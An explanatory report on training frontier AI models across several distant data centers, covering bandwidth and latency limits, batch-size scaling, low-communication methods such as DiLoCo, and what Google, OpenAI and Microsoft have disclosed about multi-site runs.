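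Epoch AI extrapolated this result a very long way, to a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens, and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. One of the largest models in the Cerebras study had 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, so Epoch's dataset is about 20,000 times as large. The batch would be more than 17 times as large as the largest DeepSeek used for v3.

The work by Zhang and colleagues offers a partial check. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the batch size at which a model needs 20% more tokens than the minimum. In the formula above, that point is a fifth of the critical batch size as defined there, or 220 million tokens in Epoch's case. The law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to a small model gives about 360 million for the same dataset. The two estimates are reasonably close, although both come from small models.

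An older theory predicts that the critical batch size grows more slowly. It holds that the closer a model is to the best possible predictions, the more examples it takes to find out which way to adjust it. From this, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived growth with the sixth root of training compute, which is equivalent to the cube root of the number of tokens under the Chinchilla rule. Starting from the Cerebras results at 100 billion tokens, cube-root growth would give a critical batch of about 300 million tokens for Epoch's dataset, a little over a quarter of 1.1 billion.

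Larger batches would remove most of the difficulty for a run of 2e29 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, that run would use about 800 trillion tokens, for which the square-root law gives a critical batch of about 700 million tokens. A 300-day run at that batch size would update the model only once every 23 seconds. With 6 Pbps on the 11,000 km ring, each synchronization would take 0.22 seconds and add about 1% to the run, even if none of it overlapped with computation.

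### Timing the 10 GW network

In 2025, Epoch AI applied this reasoning to its 100-day run of 5e28 FLOP on the network of 23 sites beside gas plants. The sites would form a 4,800 km ring and train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 4 trillion of its parameters for each token.

With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the model needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each batch. Epoch wanted synchronization to take no more than 5% of that time, or roughly 250 milliseconds, so that the run would last at most five days longer even if synchronization did not overlap with computation.

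The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits. Epoch used a ring in which data travels in both directions at once, so each link carries the gradient about once in each direction, and the exchange takes one lap of the ring instead of two. At 6 Pbps, sending the gradient takes 190 milliseconds. The lap adds 24, for a total of about 220 milliseconds and an overhead of about 4.5%.

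Epoch also checked smaller sources of delay. Converting the signal from light to electricity and back takes 28 microseconds at each site, or less than a millisecond for all 23. With a thousand sites, the conversions would take 28 milliseconds, longer than light takes to travel the whole ring. Transmission errors would cause about one packet to be resent per synchronization, adding another millisecond.

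The servers themselves could handle the traffic. The smallest site, at roughly 300 MW, would have about 1,530 racks, each with 72 network ports of 400 gigabits per second. Together the ports could send and receive 44 Pbps. The site would need 12 Pbps for its links to its two neighbors, leaving the rest for traffic between its own buildings.

Several assumptions changed between 2024 and 2025, which makes the results hard to compare directly:

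| Assumption | 2024 example | 2025 example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16 trillion, all used for every token | 72 trillion, 4 trillion used per token |
| Training tokens | About 310 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| Batch size | 60 million tokens | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Bits per gradient number | 8 | 16 |
| Ring | One direction, 11,000 km | Both directions, 4,800 km |
| Bandwidth | 51.2 Tbps | 6 Pbps |
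| Duration | 300 days | 100 days |
| Time for communication | The whole run | At most 5% of computing time |
| Size of run | 3e28 FLOP | 5e28 FLOP |

Some of these changes cancel out. Using 16 bits doubles the traffic, but sending in both directions halves the load on each, so the time to send the gradient is 16N/F in both cases. A sparse model needs 18 times as much communication relative to computation, because each token passes through only 4 trillion parameters, but a large batch produces gradients for all 72 trillion, and the sites have to exchange the whole gradient. The batch is also about 18 times larger, which almost exactly offsets this.

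That leaves bandwidth, duration and the share of the run spent communicating. The 2025 case has 117 times the bandwidth and a third of the duration, and it allows about 4% of the run for sending data. Multiplying these gives about 1.6, the ratio between the two results.

Much of the example's demanding 6 Pbps requirement also comes from using a sparse model. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters, trained on the same tokens, would use the same amount of compute but need only about 330 Tbps. Developers have moved to sparse models because a dense model would probably perform worse for the same compute.

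### If the critical batch is ten times smaller

If the extrapolation fails and the critical batch is 110 million tokens, a 100-day run at 10 GW would need 18 million updates, leaving less than half a second for each. Synchronization would still take about 220 milliseconds per update. Unless it overlapped with computation, it would lengthen the run by 45%, to about 145 days.

Extra bandwidth would reduce the overhead, but not back to 5%. The overhead would fall to about 25% with 12 Pbps and about 9% with 60 Pbps. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the 24 milliseconds of travel time would take up 5% of each step. To keep synchronizing at every step, the developer would have to choose sites closer together, overlap more of the exchange with computation, or accept a slower run. The developer could also synchronize less often, but that changes the training method.

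Even if the extrapolation holds, developers might prefer batches below the critical size. By Bergsma and colleagues' fitted formula, half of the 2,000 trillion tokens in Epoch's example are needed only to make up for the large batch. With batches of 220 million tokens, the model could reach the same quality with 1,200 trillion tokens, which the same chips could process in 60 days. It would need 5.5 million updates, and synchronizing them would add about 14 days. Synchronization would then add 23% to the training time instead of 4.5%, but the run would finish in about 74 days instead of about 105.

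This faster run uses less compute, 3e28 FLOP instead of 5e28. A ceiling in FLOP makes very large batches look better than they are, because it includes the compute spent on the extra tokens. The 5% target is also a poor guide for developers, since a run that spends more time waiting can still produce the same model sooner.

### Delay or bandwidth?

Patel and colleagues expected delay, rather than bandwidth, to be the limit in the long run. A signal takes 43.2 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, before any delay from equipment, and they thought this would be hard to overcome with standard synchronous training. Developers can buy more bandwidth. Most of the cost of a fiber route is permits and digging, so laying 1,000 fiber pairs costs only slightly more than laying 200.

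They also pointed to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra machines can speed it up. In Epoch's 10 GW case, doubling the number of chips would halve the 4.8 seconds of computing but leave the 220 milliseconds of synchronization unchanged. Training would be 1.92 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and the loss would grow with every further doubling.

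The numbers in the two analyses are compatible, but they support Epoch's view for runs of the size it considered. A delay of 43.2 milliseconds is less than 1% of a 4.8-second step. It would be a serious problem if steps took a few tenths of a second, but Patel and colleagues didn't say how long they expected a step to take. Their bandwidth figures also imply that sending the data would take longer than the delay. They expected about 5 Pbps between sites in one region, enough to send 400 terabytes (100 trillion parameters at 4 bytes each) in 0.64 seconds. They expected 1 Pbps between regions, so the same data would take 3.2 seconds, about 75 times as long as the coast-to-coast round trip.

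With 1 Pbps on its links, Epoch's 10 GW ring would need almost 1.2 seconds per synchronization and lose about 25% if communication didn't overlap with computation. Bandwidth is a more immediate concern than the speed of light, since Patel and colleagues considered 1 Pbps reasonable between regions, well below the 4 Pbps at the bottom of Epoch's range.

Their longer-term argument is stronger. A run 100 times larger than Epoch's might use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens and still finish in 100 days. If the critical batch grows as Bergsma and colleagues found, the time per step would shrink from 4.8 to 1.4 seconds. The 24 milliseconds of delay would still be less than 2% of each step, but keeping the overhead for sending data constant would require about 34 times the bandwidth. Developers could, at least in principle, install that much bandwidth, but they have few ways to reduce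 the delay. Epoch AI mentioned hollow fiber, which high-frequency traders already use. Light in hollow fiber isn't slowed by glass, but that would cut the travel time by only about a third.

Delay in the fiber is also more predictable than delay caused by the machines. Because every chip waits for the others, a single "straggler" running 10% slow can slow the entire run by 10%. Patel and colleagues described a training run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which more and more chips became slightly slower. Utilization gradually fell from 40% to 30%, until engineers removed the slow machines and restarted from a saved copy of the model. In a run with a million chips, the same drop would waste as much computing capacity as leaving 250,000 of them idle.

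Failures can be worse, since one broken chip among 100,000 can force all of them to go back to the last saved copy of the model. Patel and colleagues thought that training at this scale requires software that limits the damage to a few chips, and that Google was ahead of its competitors in developing it.

These problems come mainly from the number of chips, so a single 10 GW campus would have them too. Epoch's assumed 30% utilization probably already includes some of the loss, since it is based on earlier training runs. But Epoch also assumed that developers had solved the coordination problems inside each site, and its 220 milliseconds allows no time for a site that finishes late. Giving a slower site a smaller share of the batch would compensate for a lasting difference in speed, but not for a sudden slowdown. The links between sites also add more things that can break, as Epoch acknowledged.

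### Limits inside the cluster

Some limits on training apply even when all the chips are in one place. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarizes the paper by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a three-month run larger than about 2e28 FLOP can't use current chips efficiently, and one larger than about 2e31 FLOP is impossible with ordinary training methods. The paper itself rounds these to 1e28 and 1e31.

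The lower limit comes from moving data in and out of chips. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so with small enough matrices the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. For an H100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the arithmetic and the data movement take equal time at about 900 rows.

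If compute grows tenfold and the duration stays the same, a training run needs ten times as many chips. Under the Chinchilla rule, though, the model has only about three times as many parameters, so the work in each layer for one batch grows much more slowly than the number of chips. Engineers therefore have to divide that work into smaller parts, which increases the traffic between chips.

Spreading the chips over several campuses doesn't change this limit. Each campus takes part of the batch, just as groups of chips inside a single campus would, so each chip still gets a piece of about the same size.

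The 2e29 FLOP ceiling is open to question because it is ten times higher than the point where efficiency starts to fall. Larger batches are again the most promising solution, because they give each chip more to do between updates. Epoch AI calculated that if batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found, efficiency would not start to fall until about 3e30 FLOP. Faster connections between servers would also help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that specialized connections already on sale could support runs of about 1e30 FLOP.

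The upper limit, which Epoch calls the latency wall, comes from the minimum time that each batch takes. A batch passes through the layers of the model one at a time, forward and then backward, and tensor parallelism adds an exchange between chips after each matrix multiplication. With two multiplications per layer in each direction, the largest possible model is:

N = T × B / (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

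Epoch AI assumed 120 layers, 9 microseconds per exchange, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training. Under these assumptions, each update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. The largest model that can be trained in the three months has about 400 trillion parameters and requires 2e31 FLOP.

This limit isn't directly comparable with the 6e31 FLOP that distance alone would allow, because that calculation used batches 15 times larger and a 300-day run. Distance is a small problem in Epoch's projections only because the batches are large. With batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, the 11,000 km ring would limit a run to about 2e28 FLOP, a thousand times below the latency wall.

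In its 2024 report, Epoch AI also calculated the latency wall with batches of 60 million tokens, using 120 microseconds per layer and a model that gets deeper as it grows, and again got 700 trillion parameters and 6e31 FLOP. A model of that size would have about 900 layers and need about 110 milliseconds per update inside the cluster, as long as two laps of the 11,000 km ring take. A multi-site run would have both delays, because the last exchange between sites can't start until the backward pass is finished. Together they would lower the limit to about 2e31 FLOP, still ten times the 2e30 at the top of Epoch's range for pooled power.

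## Training methods that need less communication between sites

The calculations so far assume that sites combine their gradients after every batch. Sites can also train separately and combine their results only occasionally, which lets them use much slower links. The resulting model then differs from the one a single site would have produced, so it may be worse for the same compute. Most experiments on these methods are designed to measure how much worse.

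### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, in which separate devices train one shared model on their own data. One round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H ordinary steps (one batch and one update each) without contacting the others.
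3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting parameters, and every site begins the next round from the result.

With M sites, where θ_old is the shared starting point and θ_m is what site m has after H steps, this is:

Δ = (θ_old − θ₁ + θ_old − θ₂ + … + θ_old − θ_M) / M

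θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after H steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The average change is a drop of 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter was already falling, it would end up somewhat below 0.92. In the 2023 experiments, plain averaging performed poorly and momentum worked best.

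The differences are as large as a gradient, but the sites exchange them only once every H steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. In Epoch's 10 GW network, each link would carry about 1.15 petabits in each direction every 4.8 seconds, or 240 Tbps on average. With H = 100, it would carry the same amount every eight minutes, or 2.4 Tbps on average.

If the chips wait during the exchange, the links still need more capacity than the average data rate. To keep the wait to 5% of computing time, the network would need about 48 Tbps per link, compared with 6 Pbps when the sites synchronize at every step. A single switch in Epoch's 2024 example has more capacity than 48 Tbps.

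Infrequent exchanges would also solve the problem of a small critical batch. If the critical batch is 110 million tokens, synchronizing at every step would lengthen the 10 GW run by 45%. Synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100) over the same links would lengthen it by less than 0.5%.

### The cost in model quality

The copies drift apart during the H steps, so averaging them doesn't give exactly the model that one continuous run would have produced. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters. Eight groups of chips, standing in for eight sites, exchanged their changes every 500 steps, 128 times in all. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and number of updates. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

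That comparison probably favors DiLoCo, because the ordinary run had to use batches eight times the normal size. With the normal batch size and eight times as many updates, ordinary training reached 14.72 using the same compute, but took eight times as long.

Raising H, the number of steps between exchanges, from 50 to 1,000 cut traffic to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9%.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for ordinary training and for DiLoCo, on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with H = 30. They then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss (average prediction error) was above or below that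 of ordinary training.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | Not trained |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not trained |

A replica is one copy of the model with its own group of chips, so each replica corresponds to one site. The penalty grows with the number of replicas and mostly shrinks as the model gets larger. With two replicas, DiLoCo performs better than ordinary training for models with 2.4 billion parameters or more.

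That advantage appears even when the run isn't split up. Charles and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, and it beat ordinary training at every size. The outer optimizer seems to improve training slightly in general. A developer with one big campus could use it too, so the fairest way to measure the effect of distance is to compare several replicas with one. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas matched one, and four had a loss about 0.5% higher.

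Small differences in loss matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, the 1.1% increase in loss with eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters is equivalent to losing about 20% of the compute, and the 0.29% increase with four replicas at 10 billion parameters to losing about 6%.

The number of steps between exchanges, H, mattered less than the number of replicas. Loss rose slowly as H increased from 5 to 300, and more slowly for larger models. Oddly, H = 1 gave the worst results.

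DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches than ordinary training did. According to the fitted formula, the best total batch size doubles when the number of replicas goes from one to eight, so each replica works with batches a quarter as large.

### Spreading out and compressing the exchange

A hundredfold cut in average traffic may reduce the link speed needed by much less than a hundredfold. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, keeping chips computing 95% of the time while training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 required 687 Gbps between sites with ordinary training and 72 Gbps with H = 100. Ordinary training can overlap part of its traffic with computation in every step, whereas basic DiLoCo sends its traffic in one large exchange every H steps, most of which can't overlap with computation.

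In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to fix this. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and staggered the exchanges, so that each fragment was still exchanged every 100 steps but the link never carried the whole model at once. They let the chips continue training while a fragment was in transit, then blended the incoming version with the local one. They also rounded each number to 4 bits before sending it.

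One experiment compared Streaming DiLoCo with ordinary training on a model with 1 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens. Both runs ended with a loss of 2.45, but ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, or 400 times less. Over a 1 Gbps link, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run just under 9, two hours more than with unlimited bandwidth. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two of three standard tests and about two points lower on the third.

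Letting the chips continue computing while updates are in transit also makes long distances much easier to handle. In a test with 500 million parameters, updates arriving up to ten steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the researchers recommended a limit of five. In the 10 GW network, five steps would take 24 seconds, a thousand times longer than a signal needs to travel around the ring. If this result holds for large models, the speed of light no longer limits where campuses can be.

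For the same network, streaming would reduce the bandwidth needed per link from 48 Tbps to about 2.4 Tbps, since the exchange could use the full eight minutes. Rounding to 4 bits could in principle reduce it to 0.6 Tbps, but this is less certain because sites in the ring described earlier pass on partial sums. They would have to round those sums again at each site or use more bandwidth to avoid it. In the 2025 method, each replica rounds only its own changes and adds up what it receives at full precision.

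Sites can also compress the exchange by sending only some of the numbers. Douillard and colleagues found that this hurt the model noticeably, especially when they dropped values at random, whereas rounding to 4 bits did not. Other groups have tried to limit the damage with error feedback, in which each site stores what it left out and adds it to a later exchange. According to Epoch AI, a method called SparseLoCo combines this with rounding and DiLoCo, and the company Covenant AI has applied it to a model with 72 billion parameters. Epoch thinks the loss in quality from such methods looks modest, but notes that many remain untested at scale or in combination.

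### Not waiting for the slowest site

Streaming DiLoCo still needs every site to take part in every exchange, so one failed site holds up the others, just as one slow chip holds up an ordinary run. In April 2026, a Google team removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Each group of chips has its own independent training run, called a learner. A separate program on ordinary processors, the syncer, collects fragments from the learners, combines them and sends back the result.

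The syncer can go ahead with as few as one learner. If there is time before the next fragment is due, it waits briefly for more learners. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update. A failed learner gets a weight of zero until it returns, then copies the current state from another learner to catch up.

The short wait mattered in a test that trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight learners, using two generations of Google's chips that ran at different speeds. Waiting for all eight learners left the chips idle 16% of the time. Going ahead as soon as one learner reported kept the chips busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the short wait brought the score back up to 37.0 and still kept the chips busy.

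To study failures, the team simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds on average. The table shows what share of the cluster's time goes to useful training.

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stops at each failure | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
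| Ordinary training, continues on fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with 27%. Comparing 88% with 58% is fairer, because developers already know how to continue training on fewer chips. The assumption that each chip fails once a year is also deliberately harsh on the ordinary method.

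These figures matter for very large runs, such as one on Epoch's 10 GW network, which would have about 3.7 million chips. The team's rule of thumb is that a run with M learners loses about the same share of its time as an ordinary run with M times fewer chips. With one learner at each of the 23 sites, the network would lose roughly 12% of its time, as an ordinary cluster of 160,000 chips would. An ordinary run across all 3.7 million chips would lose more than 60%. A single 10 GW campus could also divide its chips into learners, though, so this supports the method more than the use of multiple sites.

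In tests, model quality was about the same as with ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with eight learners averaged 69.8 on text tasks, with failures simulated at the scale of 1.2 million chips. Ordinary training averaged 69.7 under the same failures and 70.1 without failures. Results were comparable for a 9-billion-parameter model and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

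Douillard reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. This is good evidence that the software works between distant sites, but the announcement doesn't include a comparison of the model's quality with that of a conventionally trained one.

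The ability to leave and rejoin would also suit campuses that have to cut their power use during peak demand. In another test, the team added learners for part of a run, as if spare chips had become available at night. With four times the usual number of learners for half the computation, training took 38% less time, compared with 20% less for ordinary training under the same pattern.

### What runs over the internet add

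Volunteer projects have pushed these methods furthest because they have the slowest connections. INTELLECT-1, by the company Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 6e22 FLOP. Its contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging their changes to the model, rounded to 8 bits. Epoch AI estimates that it is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from the same period that used similar compute.

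Epoch puts the largest completed internet runs at 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, the basis for the thousandfold gap with the frontier mentioned earlier. It argues that bandwidth is not what limits them to this size. Rounding values to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of them would let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times larger. Since a larger model also needs more data, the run would use 64 times the compute. Streaming could add another factor of four.

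Together these steps would allow a training run of about 1.5e25 FLOP, slightly smaller than GPT-4's. Grok 4's run used more than 30 times as much compute, so Epoch's optimism about bandwidth also depends on techniques beyond those in its worked example.

The harder problem for volunteers is getting enough chips. The largest active network Epoch found, Covenant AI's Templar, sustained 9e17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP/s, enough for 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. Even a network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, would only match a site of around 1 GW and could train a model with about 3e27 FLOP.

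The compute used for training runs over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, because companies that can afford frontier amounts of compute can also afford efficient data centers.

A company with several campuses, by contrast, already has the chips and can install links thousands of times faster than a home connection. The small size of training runs over the internet is therefore weak evidence against large multi-site runs. The experience with the methods does carry over, but so far it comes from much smaller models.

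### Do the results carry over to much larger runs?

In the largest direct comparison described above, the Google model with 5 billion parameters used about 3e22 FLOP. Grok 4 used more than 10,000 times as much, and Epoch's 10 GW run would use more than a million times as much. The model in that run would have 72 trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as the largest model in the study by Charles and colleagues.

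The extrapolation is more encouraging for model size. From 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty for using four or eight replicas shrank with every increase in size. With two replicas, it fell from 0.7% to slightly below zero, though it stayed between 0.1% and 0.2% from 335 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also observed that their method improved relative to ordinary training as models grew.

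But the trend is less clear at the top of the tested range. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted separately to each method predict that four replicas would roughly match ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and slightly beat it at 10 billion. In the runs, four replicas did worse at both sizes, and the gap was larger at 10 billion. The difference is a few tenths of a percent and could be due to noise or imperfect settings. Still, if the curves can get the direction of the effect wrong at four times the size of the models they were fitted to, they are little use for predicting it at 72 trillion parameters.

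These methods become less efficient as the number of sites grows. Using the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI calculated that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and that going to 10,000 is equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 6. On the same curve, the factor for 23 sites would be about 1.8. The 10 GW run would still perform 5e28 FLOP, but the model would only be as good as one trained on a single site with about 2.7e28. A ceiling measured in FLOP doesn't account for this loss or for the tokens wasted by very large batches.

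This estimate may be too pessimistic for large models, since it comes from small ones. A developer could also avoid much of the loss by using fewer, larger groups. DiLoCo lets each group use ordinary data parallelism internally, so neighboring campuses could synchronize at every step and exchange changes with distant groups only occasionally. Researchers have tested numbers of replicas in a range that would include four groups of 2.5 GW, and the 10 billion parameter result suggests a loss closer to 6% than to half.

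Developers with good links don't need H = 100 or 4-bit numbers. With H = 10, the 10 GW network would need about 500 Tbps per link without any overlap, half of what Patel and colleagues considered reasonable between regions. The experiments therefore make it quite likely that a few campuses could train one model over ordinary long-haul capacity with a modest loss of quality. The evidence is much weaker for dozens of sites with very slow links, and the experiments don't rule out problems that appear only in much larger models.

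### Generating data and attempts at a distance

Some of the work in developing a model hardly needs fast links. A site generating synthetic data receives one copy of a finished model and sends back the text it produces. A billion tokens, at 4 bytes each, come to 32 gigabits. One gradient for the 72-trillion-parameter model is about 36,000 times larger.

Reinforcement learning needs somewhat more communication because the model keeps changing as it learns from its scored attempts. The sites that generate attempts send text and scores to the training site and receive updated parameters in return, but they never have to combine gradients with each other.

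In asynchronous reinforcement learning, sites generate attempts with a version of the model that is often two to five updates old, so new parameters can arrive in the background. A link of about 2 Tbps would be enough to send a site a fresh copy of the 72-trillion-parameter model every ten minutes.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest run of this kind over the internet, according to Epoch AI. Prime Intellect used attempts at tasks from more than 800 machines to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. If all the attempts at a task got the same score, Prime Intellect discarded them because they gave no indication of what to change. Each update therefore needed more attempts, and the machines generating them used four times as much compute as the ones doing the training.

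If the same 4-to-1 ratio held for a 10 GW run, 8 GW could be spread almost anywhere and only 2 GW would need fast connections. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at about 2.7 GW with overhead in 2028, could hold all the training chips. As reinforcement learning and synthetic data take up more of the compute, a developer has less need for very large campuses or very fast links. However, the ratio comes from one project that chose its methods to suit slow connections, and a frontier developer's ratio might be quite different.

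Generating text is limited by how fast chips can read from memory, so it uses less of their arithmetic capacity than ordinary training does. A run that consists mostly of generation would therefore probably fall short of the 5e28 FLOP that Epoch calculated for pretraining with the same power, although it would be easier to spread over 10 GW of campuses.

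## What companies have reported doing

Companies have trained large models across several data centers since at least 2023, but they have published few details. Google and OpenAI have each confirmed doing so with a leading model, without saying how far apart the buildings were. Microsoft has connected two campuses about 1,100 km apart but has not yet named a model trained on both. The best-documented long-distance run is an Nvidia test with about 3,000 chips.

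### Google's Gemini models

Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model in 2023, describes training "across multiple data centers". Google grouped its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, into "superpods" of 4,096. Each superpod held one copy of the model, and the superpods combined their gradients after every batch, whether or not they were in the same building. Google also kept extra copies of the model ready so training could restart quickly after a failure.

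Google's training run is good evidence that data parallelism between buildings works for a leading model. Google did not report the number of superpods and data centers, the bandwidth of the links or the time lost to communication. If the buildings were next to each other, exchanging gradients between them would have been only slightly harder than exchanging them within one building.

Epoch AI estimated from Gemini 2.5's 2025 release date that its training run used 5e25 to 5e26 FLOP. Google used TPUv5p chips, which come in pods of 8,960. One pod performs about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization, so the run would have needed roughly 2 to 20 pods, or 18,000 to 180,000 chips. Each pod draws about 9 MW, including cooling and other overhead, so the whole run would have drawn 20 to 200 MW. Epoch's central estimate is 40 MW.

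Epoch treats the split across several buildings as known, but its figure of two to four buildings is a guess, as is its suggestion that they might all be on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. The power estimate is based on the compute estimate, so an error in the compute estimate changes the power estimate by the same factor.

Even if training Gemini 2.5 took 200 MW, Google would not have needed more than one campus to supply it. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that the western part of its Council Bluffs campus in Iowa had close to 300 MW of IT capacity, although ordinary computing used a significant share of that. Google may have split the training across buildings because of where it had free chips. Gemini 2.5 is therefore not evidence that a developer has had to combine campuses to get enough power.

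Google's more recent network design, Virgo, is also built around the campus. Google introduced it in 2026 for AI work that exceeds the space and power of one data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). The company intends to treat a whole campus as a single system, with specialized networks for traffic between chips, between servers and between data centers. This makes large runs across buildings easier but adds no power beyond the campus supply.

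### OpenAI's GPT-4.5

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters at once. The number of clusters, the number of chips and the distances between the clusters are not public.

Another statement suggests that the distances were modest. In a paper on the power swings that large training jobs cause, OpenAI described synchronous jobs that occupy most of a data center "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". A grid can cover several states, so this doesn't rule out a long link, but it fits neighboring sites better than sites at opposite ends of the country.

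The other statement is by Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In Microsoft's November 2025 article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, he said that developers need to be able to train across multiple regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. OpenAI trained earlier models on systems Microsoft had built, so Russinovich would probably have known if GPT-4.5 had needed more than one region. But he was also promoting a new product, so he had a reason to present the problem as new.

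### Campuses in one region

Patel and colleagues made the most direct claim that a company trains single models across separate campuses. They wrote in 2024 that Google was using software called MegaScaler to divide one synchronous run among the pods on a campus and among the campuses in a region. They did not say which models Google had trained this way across campuses. They also thought MegaScaler might hold Google back, because it combines all gradients at every step, and changing that could mean rewriting much of the software. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo avoids combining all gradients at every step, but Google has reported using it only on much smaller models.

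Google has two groups of campuses that would suit such runs. Patel and colleagues estimated that Council Bluffs and the nearby Papillion campus together had more than 500 MW in 2023, much of it for TPUs. They expected these and two other sites in the area to form a training cluster of about 1 GW by 2026, and three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach 1 GW by the end of 2025. The Columbus forecast looks slightly early, since Epoch's site records show 692 MW of IT power there in February 2026, or about 830 MW with overhead.

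Patel and colleagues also wrote that Google would be able to conduct gigawatt-scale training runs across campuses in 2025. Epoch estimates that training Gemini 2.5 used at most a fifth of a gigawatt. Google may have done a larger training run since, but having 1 GW of data centers in a region is weak evidence of a 1 GW training run.

Microsoft plans to link its Fairwater 2 site in Atlanta to Fairwater 4, which it was then building nearby. Scott Guthrie, who leads Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella* (2025) that both sites would be on "one petabit network", so that Microsoft could link them at a very high rate. He did not give the distance between them. If he meant 1 Pbps between the two sites, that is a fifth of the 5 Pbps that SemiAnalysis considered reasonable within a region.

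WhiteFiber, a smaller company that operates data centers, worked with the networking company DriveNets and the storage company WEKA to build Continuum, a system that links sites within a region. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) claims 136 Tbps over 83 km of dark fiber (installed but unused), with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. The companies sell the system, and the figures come from WEKA's advertising for a presentation on October 14, 2026, where the partners promise measured results.

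The delay is at least plausible. Light needs 0.83 milliseconds to travel 83 km and back through fiber, which leaves 0.07 milliseconds for the equipment. By the formula given earlier, 136 Tbps would allow a training run of up to 8e28 FLOP in 300 days with batches of 60 million tokens, provided that all the computing overlapped with communication. That is about 160 times the size of Grok 4's run. A customer with two ordinary data centers would have far too few chips to fill the link. But WEKA's figures describe only the link, not the number of chips at either end or the speed of any training run.

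### From Wisconsin to Atlanta

Microsoft has made the most ambitious public plans for training across regions. In May 2025, Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said that the company's AI WAN, a wide-area network for AI traffic, supported up to 400 Tbps and made it possible to train across several Azure regions. The 400 Tbps could be the capacity of one link or of the whole network. If it is the whole network's capacity, a training run between two sites could have much less bandwidth.

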